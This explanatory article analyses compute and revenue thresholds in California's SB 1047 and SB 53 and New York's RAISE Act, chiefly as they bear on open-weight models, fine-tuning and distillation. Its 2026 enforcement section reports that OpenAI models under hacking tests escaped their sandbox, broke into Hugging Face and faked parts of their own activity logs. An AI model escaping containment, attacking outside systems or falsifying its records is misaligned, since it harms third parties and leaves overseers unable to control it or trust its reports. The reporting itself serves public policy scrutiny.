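# Compute thresholds in state AI laws after SB 1047: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

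## SB 1047 and the problem it posed for open-weight models (2024)

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set safety rules for the most heavily trained AI models, those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, and the legislature rewrote it in March 2026. Both laws followed SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 combined the same threshold with a test based on the cost of the computing, and it set off a long argument over whether companies could keep releasing powerful models for anyone to download.

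A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts until the model gives useful output. Training compute is the total number of operations (FLOP) this takes, not the number per second. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, and anyone can then run, copy and modify such an open-weight model outside the developer's control. People usually modify one by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on additional data. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training, so startups and academics who could never afford to train a large model can adapt an existing one. Fine-tuning can also remove the refusals that a developer has trained into a model, and much of the dispute over SB 1047 was about this.

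### How much computing 10^26 operations is

A common approximation of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where tokens are the word fragments a model learns from. For each parameter, processing a token takes about two operations, and working out how the parameter should change takes about four more. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those active parameters count. A model with 400 billion active parameters reaches 10^26 operations at about 42 trillion tokens.

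No open-weight model had reached that threshold when the bill was before the legislature. Meta reported using 3.8×10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* (2024). By the approximation above, that corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. The same model trained on 2.7 times as much text would have exceeded the threshold.

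If each rented chip sustains 4×10^14 operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. The run costs $139 million at $2 per chip-hour, and less than $100 million at any rate below about $1.44. These inputs are illustrative, but the results are close to Understanding AI's July 2024 estimate of roughly $100 million for 10^26 operations.

Faster chips have the same effect as cheaper ones. If the chips in the example were twice as fast and the rent stayed at $2, the run would cost $69 million. A law with only a compute threshold would still cover the model. SB 1047 also required a cost above $100 million, so it would no longer have covered the model, even though the model was no less capable than before. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) anticipated this in its June analysis and noted that only new legislation could then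 lower the dollar figure. SB 53 later omitted the cost condition, while the RAISE Act began with one.

### The triggers, and who answered for a model

The version of Wiener's bill that the state Senate passed in May 2024, by 32 votes to 1, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and also any model that could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. As algorithms improved, the second clause would have covered smaller and smaller models. Wiener removed it after heavy criticism and added the $100 million cost condition.

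The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), had two routes to becoming a "covered model":

- training a model with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost above $100 million; or
- fine-tuning an existing covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a compute cost above $10 million.

A model had to meet both the compute and cost thresholds, whether it was covered through training or fine-tuning. Developers were to assess the cost using average cloud market prices at the start of training or fine-tuning, so a company that owned its chips could not avoid coverage by citing lower expenses. The dollar thresholds were to rise with inflation from 2026.

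The "developer" was whoever did the qualifying training or fine-tuning, and that person bore nearly all the duties. These duties also extended to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies. Oddly, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this meant that a cheaper fine-tune was neither a covered model nor a derivative.

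| What happened to the model | Status in the final text | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|
| Training above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Covered model | Whoever trained it |
| Fine-tuning with at least 3×10^25 operations, above $10 million | New covered model | Whoever fine-tuned it |
| Fine-tuning with fewer operations, above $10 million | Derivative | Original developer |
| Fine-tuning for $10 million or less | Neither, read literally | Unclear |
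| Copying, or changes other than fine-tuning | Derivative | Original developer |

The gap looks like a drafting mistake. The June text had no dollar figure in this part of the definition, and an August amendment added the $10 million floor. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* (2024) that the floor was meant to spare people who fine-tune on a small budget from any obligations. That purpose did not require exempting the original developer as well, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047* (2024), a long defense of the bill, assumed that the original developer remained responsible for cheap fine-tunes.

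This gap would have mattered in court, because almost all fine-tuning is cheap. At the prices in the example above, $10 million buys about 7×10^24 operations, far more than anyone needs to remove a model's safeguards. But other parts of the bill narrowed the gap. The developer's testing procedure had to assess the risks of "post-training modifications", which included fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, whatever the cost. A developer could also still be at fault if the original model "materially enabled" harm caused by a cheaply fine-tuned version.

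By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Government Operations Agency had to issue regulations updating the two compute figures, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models with one seat for the open-source community. Under the clause, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* reproduces in full, the agency had to consider the amount of computing used for models found likely to cause critical harm, the thresholds in federal rules, and advice from academics, industry and open-source developers. The agency could not change the dollar figures. Mowshowitz was "very confident" that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by 2027. If so, the agency could have exempted models by raising the compute figure, but lowering it would have covered almost no additional models.

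### The open-weight objection against the clauses

A developer has little or no control over a model once other people have downloaded it. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, used this point to argue that the bill would penalize companies for opening up their models.

Much of the alarm concerned the requirement that developers be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which critics called a kill switch. For open-weight models, this objection was sound against the June text but not the final one. The June text limited the shutdown of derivatives to those "controlled by a developer" but put no such limit on covered models themselves, as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) pointed out in a letter of August 2. The final text applied the same limit to covered models,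 so the duty did not extend to copies on other people's machines. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* drew the same conclusion for published weights. Representative Zoe Lofgren had warned, in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, that no entrepreneur would build on a model that its developer could shut down. That remained a fair worry for a business renting access to a model on the developer's servers, but the developer could not shut down weights that a business had downloaded and was running itself.

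Before release, a developer had to take reasonable care to implement safeguards that would prevent the covered model *and its derivatives* from causing or materially enabling a critical harm. A separate clause forbade release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would do so. Neither of these duties of care was expressly limited to derivatives "controlled by" the developer. "Critical harm" meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little human oversight; or other harms of similar severity.

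Under SB 1047, the developer of an open-weight model would have had to judge before release how others might modify it, and could not have recalled it afterwards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended the bill but doubted that developers could make this judgment, writing, "It is not clear that this is possible." Its analysis cited leaked specifications according to which GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI's guidance was that a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Yet the bill would have made the original developer responsible for any modification that used up to nearly a third of the original compute. Understanding AI wrote that the only way to comply might be to keep the weights private.

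That last conclusion is too strong for the final text. In July the bill still required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk. The August amendments replaced this with reasonable care, the ordinary negligence standard, under which a developer must do what a reasonable person would do in the circumstances but need not succeed in preventing harm. The definition of critical harm excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harms that the developer's release had not materially enabled. Mowshowitz argued that a developer still caught by the bill would have failed to take reasonable care over its model's catastrophic risk, and should not release the model. If the rule fell harder on open models, he wrote, that would be because they were more dangerous.

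Whether a duty that sometimes keeps weights private seems justified depends mostly on how dangerous one thinks large models are. If they may help to kill thousands of people, the duty is reasonable. If the more likely harm is a costly cyberattack using a tool that also helps defenders, the duty could suppress something useful. Understanding AI found it unclear whether a court would let Meta weigh the benefits against the risk, and company lawyers tend to advise caution in such cases. The objection therefore holds in a weaker form. SB 1047 did not ban open weights, but it made publishing them above the thresholds legally riskier than selling access.

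Under SB 1047, the attorney general could seek a civil penalty for a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could reach 10 percent of the model's training compute cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or about $14 million and $42 million for the $139 million run in the example. The attorney general could also seek damages, punitive damages and court orders. After the August amendments, a developer whose violation led to neither harm nor imminent danger generally faced at most a court order.

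### Who argued what in 2024

The organizations closest to open-source development asked for changes to the bill before they asked for a veto. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener on August 8. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a nonprofit research group that publishes models, and Hugging Face runs the main site for sharing them. They compared a general-purpose model to a word processor, whose maker cannot give assurance that nobody will type a ransom note on it. They also wanted a clearer standard than "reasonable assurance" and a legal duty to revise the thresholds as models proved safe. Within days, Wiener at least partly met the request for a clearer standard. The final text required yearly revisions of the thresholds but did not oblige the agency to raise them when large models turned out harmless. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) gave this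 omission as a reason for continuing to oppose the bill after it passed.

Meta had the most to lose because its next Llama model could well have crossed 10^26 operations. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" (Washington Examiner, *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*). Google also wrote against the bill. More than 130 startup founders, joined by the startup incubator Y Combinator, warned in a letter that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech" (Local News Matters, *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation*, 2024).

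The longest case against the bill came from Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in open-source AI companies. The firm correctly said that the fine-tuning trigger had no minimum cost, which the August amendments later added. It was wrong that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the bill, because the definition of a developer already required a large amount of computing. It also cited three existing models above 3×10^25 operations as evidence that the fine-tuning trigger would soon cover startups, but that trigger counted only the operations used to fine-tune a model that was already covered. Llama 3.1, one of the three, met neither the training threshold nor the fine-tuning threshold.

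Fortune (2024) reported that in July Wiener published a letter against what he called "inaccurate, inflammatory statements" by Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz. He told a skeptical audience at Y Combinator's headquarters that he supported open source and did not want to shut it down. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who spoke after him, said he would have a hard time knowing how to comply.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill on other grounds. In its letter of August 21, it argued that weapons risks are matters of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies down. It also wrote that federal authorities should decide the balance between open and closed models because the issue involves export controls. It did not challenge the thresholds. Wiener responded that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision,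 according to Longterm Wiki's summary of his press release.

Anthropic (2024), by contrast, wrote to Newsom the same day that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It had earlier offered to support the bill if it was amended, and it judged the new text to be about halfway between its proposals and the original. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig supported the bill without such doubts. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called it the "bare minimum" of effective regulation and wrote that it required no license or agency permission before training.

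### The veto

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) criticized the bill's thresholds and barely mentioned open weights. He asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations used to develop a model or on "the system's actual risks". He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used, and so held large models to strict standards even when they performed basic functions. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not rule out a California-only law, provided it was based on evidence.

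Supporters had answered most of Newsom's objections before he wrote them. They said the compute threshold determined which developers had to look for danger, and the bill then required those developers to assess actual risk, as Newsom wanted, by asking whether a model was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm. They added that a high threshold exempted everyone else. Mowshowitz thought that regulating by capability, which is how he described the European Union's AI Act, would slow the industry far more and prevent less harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had conceded that the threshold could be wrong in either direction, since a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day prove dangerous and one trained with 10^26 might prove harmless. It had therefore given the state power to revise the figure.

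That reply works better for the compute threshold than for the cost threshold. If a dangerous model had cost $20 million to train, it would have been exempt however far the agency lowered the compute threshold. Wiener had added the $100 million condition to reassure startups and open-source developers, but it meant the bill could not cover the smaller models that Newsom described.

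## SB 53: a compute line, a revenue line and the first year in force (2025 to 2026)

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics to draw up a framework for regulating the largest models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report recommended "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose enough for others to check them.

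The group advised against relying on any single number as a threshold. It pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which uses 10^25 operations as a default sign of systemic risk but lets the regulator also consider benchmark results, dataset size or the number of users. It wrote that governments should be able to replace the metric as well as update its value. It also cautioned against thresholds based on company size, because small firms such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek could make influential and risky models, while a size test might cover large firms from other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

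SB 53 still ended up with a company-size threshold. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025 and rebuilt it in July around the group's recommendations, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. He then cut it back to meet opponents' objections. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written two days before final passage, lists the changes. The revenue above which a company counted as a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million. The bill no longer covered models below the compute threshold, and developers above that threshold but below the revenue line got lighter duties. The changes also removed the attorney general's power to revise the definitions by regulation and a requirement for independent audits from 2030, and they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1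 million. The bill passed the Assembly 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on September 29.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted the expert report to argue against the revenue threshold. Their objection is partly right, but weaker than the quotation suggests, because revenue matters only for a developer that has already passed the compute threshold. A bank with $50 billion in revenue that experiments with small models, for example, has no obligations under SB 53. The concern about small companies with dangerous models is stronger.

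### Two tiers of duties

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, so a very large model that only forecast the weather would probably fall outside the law. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Unlike SB 1047, the law has no cost condition.

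| Matter | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report, due by the time of release | Developer's website, a way to contact it, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use | Also summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Frontier AI framework | Not required | Must publish it, follow it and review it every year |
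| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state within 15 days; alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same |
| Risks from internal use of models | No regular report | Summary to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
| False or misleading statements | Banned on catastrophic risk | Also banned on compliance with its framework |
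| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against safety staff, who must receive notice of their rights | Also an anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Civil penalty | None under the penalty clause | Up to $1 million per violation |

The heavier tier's main requirement is the framework, in which a large frontier developer must describe how it tests models for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it uses outside evaluators and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The law sets no standard for these practices, but it requires the company to follow its framework.

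Most of these duties refer to "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

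The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, and only the attorney general can sue under it. A smaller frontier developer that skips its transparency report therefore breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under that clause. Its safety staff can still sue over retaliation.

### What the text means for open weights

SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models. It defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination ...". Putting weights online for download fits that definition, so the developer must publish its transparency report before the weights or at the same time. Sending weights to an outside laboratory for testing does not count, because the definition excludes sharing whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The developer can put the required facts in a model card, the document that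 usually accompanies a published model. A careful open-weight release already includes nearly everything a company in the lighter tier must report.

The framework must also describe how the company protects "unreleased model weights" from theft, but it doesn't have to cover weights the company has made public.

SB 53's omissions matter more to open-weight developers than its provisions. The law contains no shutdown requirement, no ban on releasing a dangerous model, no audit requirement and no duty of care over modified copies. Newsom has since signed separate legislation on independent audits, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). SB 53 leaves other law in place, so someone harmed by a model could still try an ordinary negligence claim.

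SB 53 still puts some pressure on large developers that publish model weights. Catastrophic risk includes risk from a model's deployment, and a company that publishes weights can foresee that someone will remove the safeguards. If its framework says it will withhold models above some level of danger, it breaks the law by publishing one, although the company chooses the level. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already public in similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot dismiss a risk by pointing out that a rival's open model gives the same answers.

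Incident reporting is less clear. The 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that cannot see how people use its published model has no duty to look for incidents. If it learns that a modified copy has contributed to deaths, the text leaves unclear whether the incident still concerns "its" model. The trade groups had asked for a statement that a developer's obligations end once an unaffiliated party has substantially modified the model, but the legislature passed the bill without one.

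### Four cases

Suppose a developer uses 9×10^25 operations for initial training and another 2×10^25 for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training rewards its successes. Neither stage crosses the threshold alone, but SB 53 counts the original run together with "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The total is 1.1×10^26 operations, so this is a frontier model. Reinforcement learning also involves generating many practice answers, and SB 53 does not specify whether those operations count. It refers to "computing for" these stages, which most naturally includes them.

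A company with $50 million in revenue that publishes the weights of a model trained with 2×10^26 operations is a frontier developer under SB 53, but not a large one. With the same chips and rental price as in the SB 1047 example, the training run would cost about $278 million, so the company would need investors' money to pay for it. It must publish the basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and follow the whistleblower rules, but it does not have to assess the model's risks. If a bigger company controls it, their revenues are combined, and it may count as a large frontier developer.

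A company with $2 billion in revenue that publishes the same model has every duty in the right-hand column of the table. It must have a framework, follow it, and summarize its risk assessments when it releases the weights. The maximum penalty for breaking its framework is $1 million per violation, which is 0.05 percent of its revenue. The revenue line is hard to defend on safety grounds here. Once weights are public, the size of the company that trained them makes no difference to what people can do with them. Size may matter more when companies sell access, since a large company may well reach more users than a small one. The better defense of the revenue line is that small companies cannot afford as much paperwork, though a company that can raise $278 million for a training run can presumably afford some compliance work.

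The hardest case is a startup that lightly fine-tunes someone else's open model, trained with 3×10^26 operations, because two clauses lead to different results. The definition of a frontier model counts the original run as well as later changes, so the startup's version is a frontier model even if the startup added only 10^21 operations. But a frontier developer is someone who has trained a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of computing, and the startup has used only a hundred-thousandth of that amount.

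The startup very probably has no obligations under SB 53. One could argue that the second clause borrows the counting rule from the first, so that the original 3×10^26 operations count toward the startup's total. But that reading would make the words "the person has used" almost redundant, and it would fit badly with the legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The Assembly committee described a frontier developer as someone with access to the threshold amount of computing, which also favors the startup.

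Nobody else owes a transparency report on the startup's version either, since the original developer did not deploy it. Under SB 1047, the original developer would have been responsible for many such copies. The same gap can occur when the added training is much heavier. If one company publishes a model trained with 6×10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds another 6×10^25, the result is a frontier model, but neither company is a frontier developer. SB 53 also does not address knowledge distillation, the training of a smaller model on a larger model or its outputs, and has no clause that adds the larger model's computing to the smaller one's total.

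### Which models are above the threshold

Developers of the most capable models often do not disclose how much computing they used, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI training, keeps a list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which runs to about mid-2025. It estimates that xAI's Grok-3 used 4.6×10^26 operations and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used 1.5×10^26, though it labels the Claude estimate speculative. These are the only two models on the list above 10^26, and neither company published the weights at release. The largest open-weight model on the list is still Llama 3.1, which is well below 10^26.

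The number of models above the threshold is almost certainly higher by now. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Estimates for individual models are highly uncertain. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often infers compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known figures. A model estimated this way at 6×10^25 could be above or below the threshold.

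Chinese open-weight developers disclose more, and their published figures imply training compute far below the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025). By the usual approximation (6 × active parameters × tokens), that is about 3.3×10^24 operations. Moonshot AI's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens for its model, or about 3×10^24 operations. Each model used roughly a thirtieth of the threshold.

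This weakens the trade groups' case against the revenue line. Their example was DeepSeek, but SB 53 would not cover DeepSeek-V3 even without a revenue line. The Assembly committee made a similar mistake when it listed DeepSeek's R1 among examples of frontier models. DeepSeek built R1 from V3 by reinforcement learning, at a computing cost of about $294,000, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). At $2 per chip-hour, that buys about 2×10^23 operations, too few to bring R1 near the threshold in the bill the committee was analyzing.

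Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published on July 26, 2026, comes closer. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes it as the largest open-weight release up to then. Both that paper and the model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, list 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. To reach 10^26 operations in initial training, K3 would need about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as K2. With 36 trillion, the number that *ÜberWeb* (2026) gives for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the total would be about 2.2×10^25. K3 would then cross the line only if reinforcement learning used more than three times as much computing as initial training. It is probably below the line, but by less than a factor of thirty.

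Yet K3 performed almost as well as the best closed models of its time. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports that it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on one test of professional work and second only to Claude Fable 5 on another. This is partly because K3 was more efficient than K2, a gain that *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* puts at roughly 2.5 times. If K3 is below the compute threshold, Moonshot has no duties for it under SB 53, whatever the company's revenue. The law does not limit its definitions to American companies, so a Chinese developer above the threshold would have the same duties as Meta. However, California might struggle to collect a penalty from a developer with no presence in the state.

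### Compliance and enforcement in 2026

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Several of the largest companies already had the kind of document it requires. In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic cited its own Responsible Scaling Policy and similar approaches at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. The law made such promises enforceable, but a company can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July that, according to the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines.

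The same month, OpenAI disclosed that models being tested for hacking ability had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face. An official of the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, told a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, partly because the late amendments of 2025 narrowed the definition to incidents that cause actual harm.

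The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit this deception. KQED wrote that the exclusion covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing hacking. Mission Local reported that the agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs, so the incident was at least arguably reportable.

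Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. By September he was calling it a mistake that the law had not covered the attack, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, including its cybersecurity protections during model development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

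In November 2026 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites in its caption the state's Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance. Both apply regardless of how much computing a company used or how much revenue it had. Neither the caption nor the opening allegations cite SB 53, though a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". SB 53 penalizes such a failure when the policy is part of a published framework.

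### The annual review of the definitions

SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise the compute figures, but under SB 53 the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, it must report on whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider input from the open-source community, academics, industry and government bodies, as well as federal and international thresholds. It must also consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition will apply to them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

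A compute threshold does well on the first two of these criteria, since a developer can plan how much compute it will use but cannot be sure what a model will be able to do until after training. The threshold is hard to verify, as Epoch AI's error margins show. The Assembly committee expected that the department might recommend criteria based on capabilities instead.

The department will have reasons to move the figure in both directions. If Epoch AI's projection holds, hundreds of models will exceed 10^26 by 2030, many of them well behind the frontier, and the figure would have to rise to keep the law focused on the frontier. Kimi K3 suggests that a model below the line can come close to the frontier, which is a reason to lower the figure or change the metric. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists which companies to cover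 among the design decisions California faces at the start of implementation. Lowering the figure would matter a great deal to open-weight developers. At 10^25, the European default, a model like Llama 3.1 would count, and probably Kimi K3, but DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 would still be exempt.

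## The RAISE Act: from compute cost to revenue (2025 to 2026)

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act while SB 53 was still before California's legislature. The bill, sponsored by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, stayed much closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 did. The Senate approved it on June 12, 2025 (*Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, 2025). It kept a $100 million cost condition and a ban on releasing dangerous models, and it also had a rule on knowledge distillation, which SB 53 lacks. Nine months later, New York replaced the whole text with one modeled on SB 53.

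### The cost tests in the June text

The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had two routes to becoming a frontier model:

- training a model with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost above $100 million; or
- distilling a smaller model from a model that met both of those conditions, at a compute cost above $5 million.

The duties fell only on a "large developer", meaning someone who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. A company whose model met the 10^26 and $100 million conditions had already spent that much, so the total could exclude only developers whose frontier models were all distilled.

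A startup that spent $6 million distilling a model from a rival's frontier model would have produced a frontier model, because the cost exceeded $5 million. But the startup would have no duties, because its total spending would be far below the $100 million that defines a large developer. It would have to train 17 such models to pass that threshold. The clause therefore did little about companies that cheaply reproduce the abilities of someone else's model. It mostly reached companies that had trained an expensive model themselves and then distilled a smaller one from it.

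The clause was narrow in other ways too. It covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, and only smaller models with capabilities similar to the original's. It did not cover a model distilled from another distilled model. Developers of closed models often keep their training costs secret, so a distiller might not have known whether the original model had cost enough for the clause to apply.

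An earlier print of the bill, also published by the New York State Senate, treated distilled models as frontier models regardless of cost and put the $5 million test in the definition of a large developer. A company with a $200 million model would then have had the full set of duties for a small version it distilled for $50,000. Moving the test exempted cheap distilled models, which matter to open-weight users because small models can run on modest hardware.

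Suppose a company spends $90 million to train a model with 1.2×10^26 operations. The model exceeds the compute threshold but not the cost threshold, so it is not a frontier model. With the chips from the SB 1047 example, the run takes about 83 million chip-hours, so the company pays $1.08 per chip-hour in rent. At $2 per chip-hour, the same run would cost $167 million and the model would be a frontier model.

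Spending on the $90 million model would not have counted toward the company's $100 million total either. The company could have spent $270 million training three such models without becoming a large developer. The text also excluded failed attempts and experiments, because it defined compute cost as the cost of the "final training run".

### What the June text meant for open weights

The June text had no exemption for open-weight models and no shutdown requirement. Its definition of "deploy" included making a model available for others to modify or copy, so it covered publishing the weights. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and implement appropriate safeguards. The testing procedure had to cover whether someone could modify the model in a way that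 made it more dangerous.

The strictest clause barred a large developer from deploying a model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* described the ban as applying when a company's own tests found such a risk. The clause was broader, so a developer whose tests had missed the danger could still have violated it.

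For open-weight developers, much depended on when they had to answer for what other people did with a model. Harm inflicted by someone else counted only if all of these conditions held:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm;
- the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities; and
- different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

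Under the earlier print, the only test was whether the developer had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. Because the added conditions were part of the definition of critical harm, they also narrowed the deployment ban.

This was better for open-weight developers than SB 1047. It is easy to foresee that someone will remove a model's safeguards, but much harder to show that a mass-casualty attack is a *probable* consequence of publishing its weights. The condition about prevention protected them less, since a court might have decided that keeping the weights private was a reasonable security measure. A developer could hand over its duties only by transferring all its intellectual property rights in the model, which an ordinary open license does not do.

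Large developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours of learning about them. These included the theft, malicious use or "inadvertent release" of model weights, and critical failures of controls, including "controls limiting the ability to modify a frontier model". An incident counted only if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

Deliberately publishing weights is not an inadvertent release, but people often fine-tune published models to remove their refusals. A developer that learned of this would have had three days to decide whether a control had critically failed and whether the danger had grown. The definition made more sense for a company that keeps its weights on its own servers, where it would be a serious breach for an outsider to modify them.

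The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as well as court orders.

### The chapter amendment

Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, a week after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). She signed on the agreed condition that the legislature would amend it, a New York practice called a chapter amendment. Legislators introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026, and finished passing it on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

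The amendment moved the starting date to January 1, 2027. The June text was due to take effect on March 19, the ninetieth day after it became law, so on a literal reading it was in force for eight days before the amendment repealed it.

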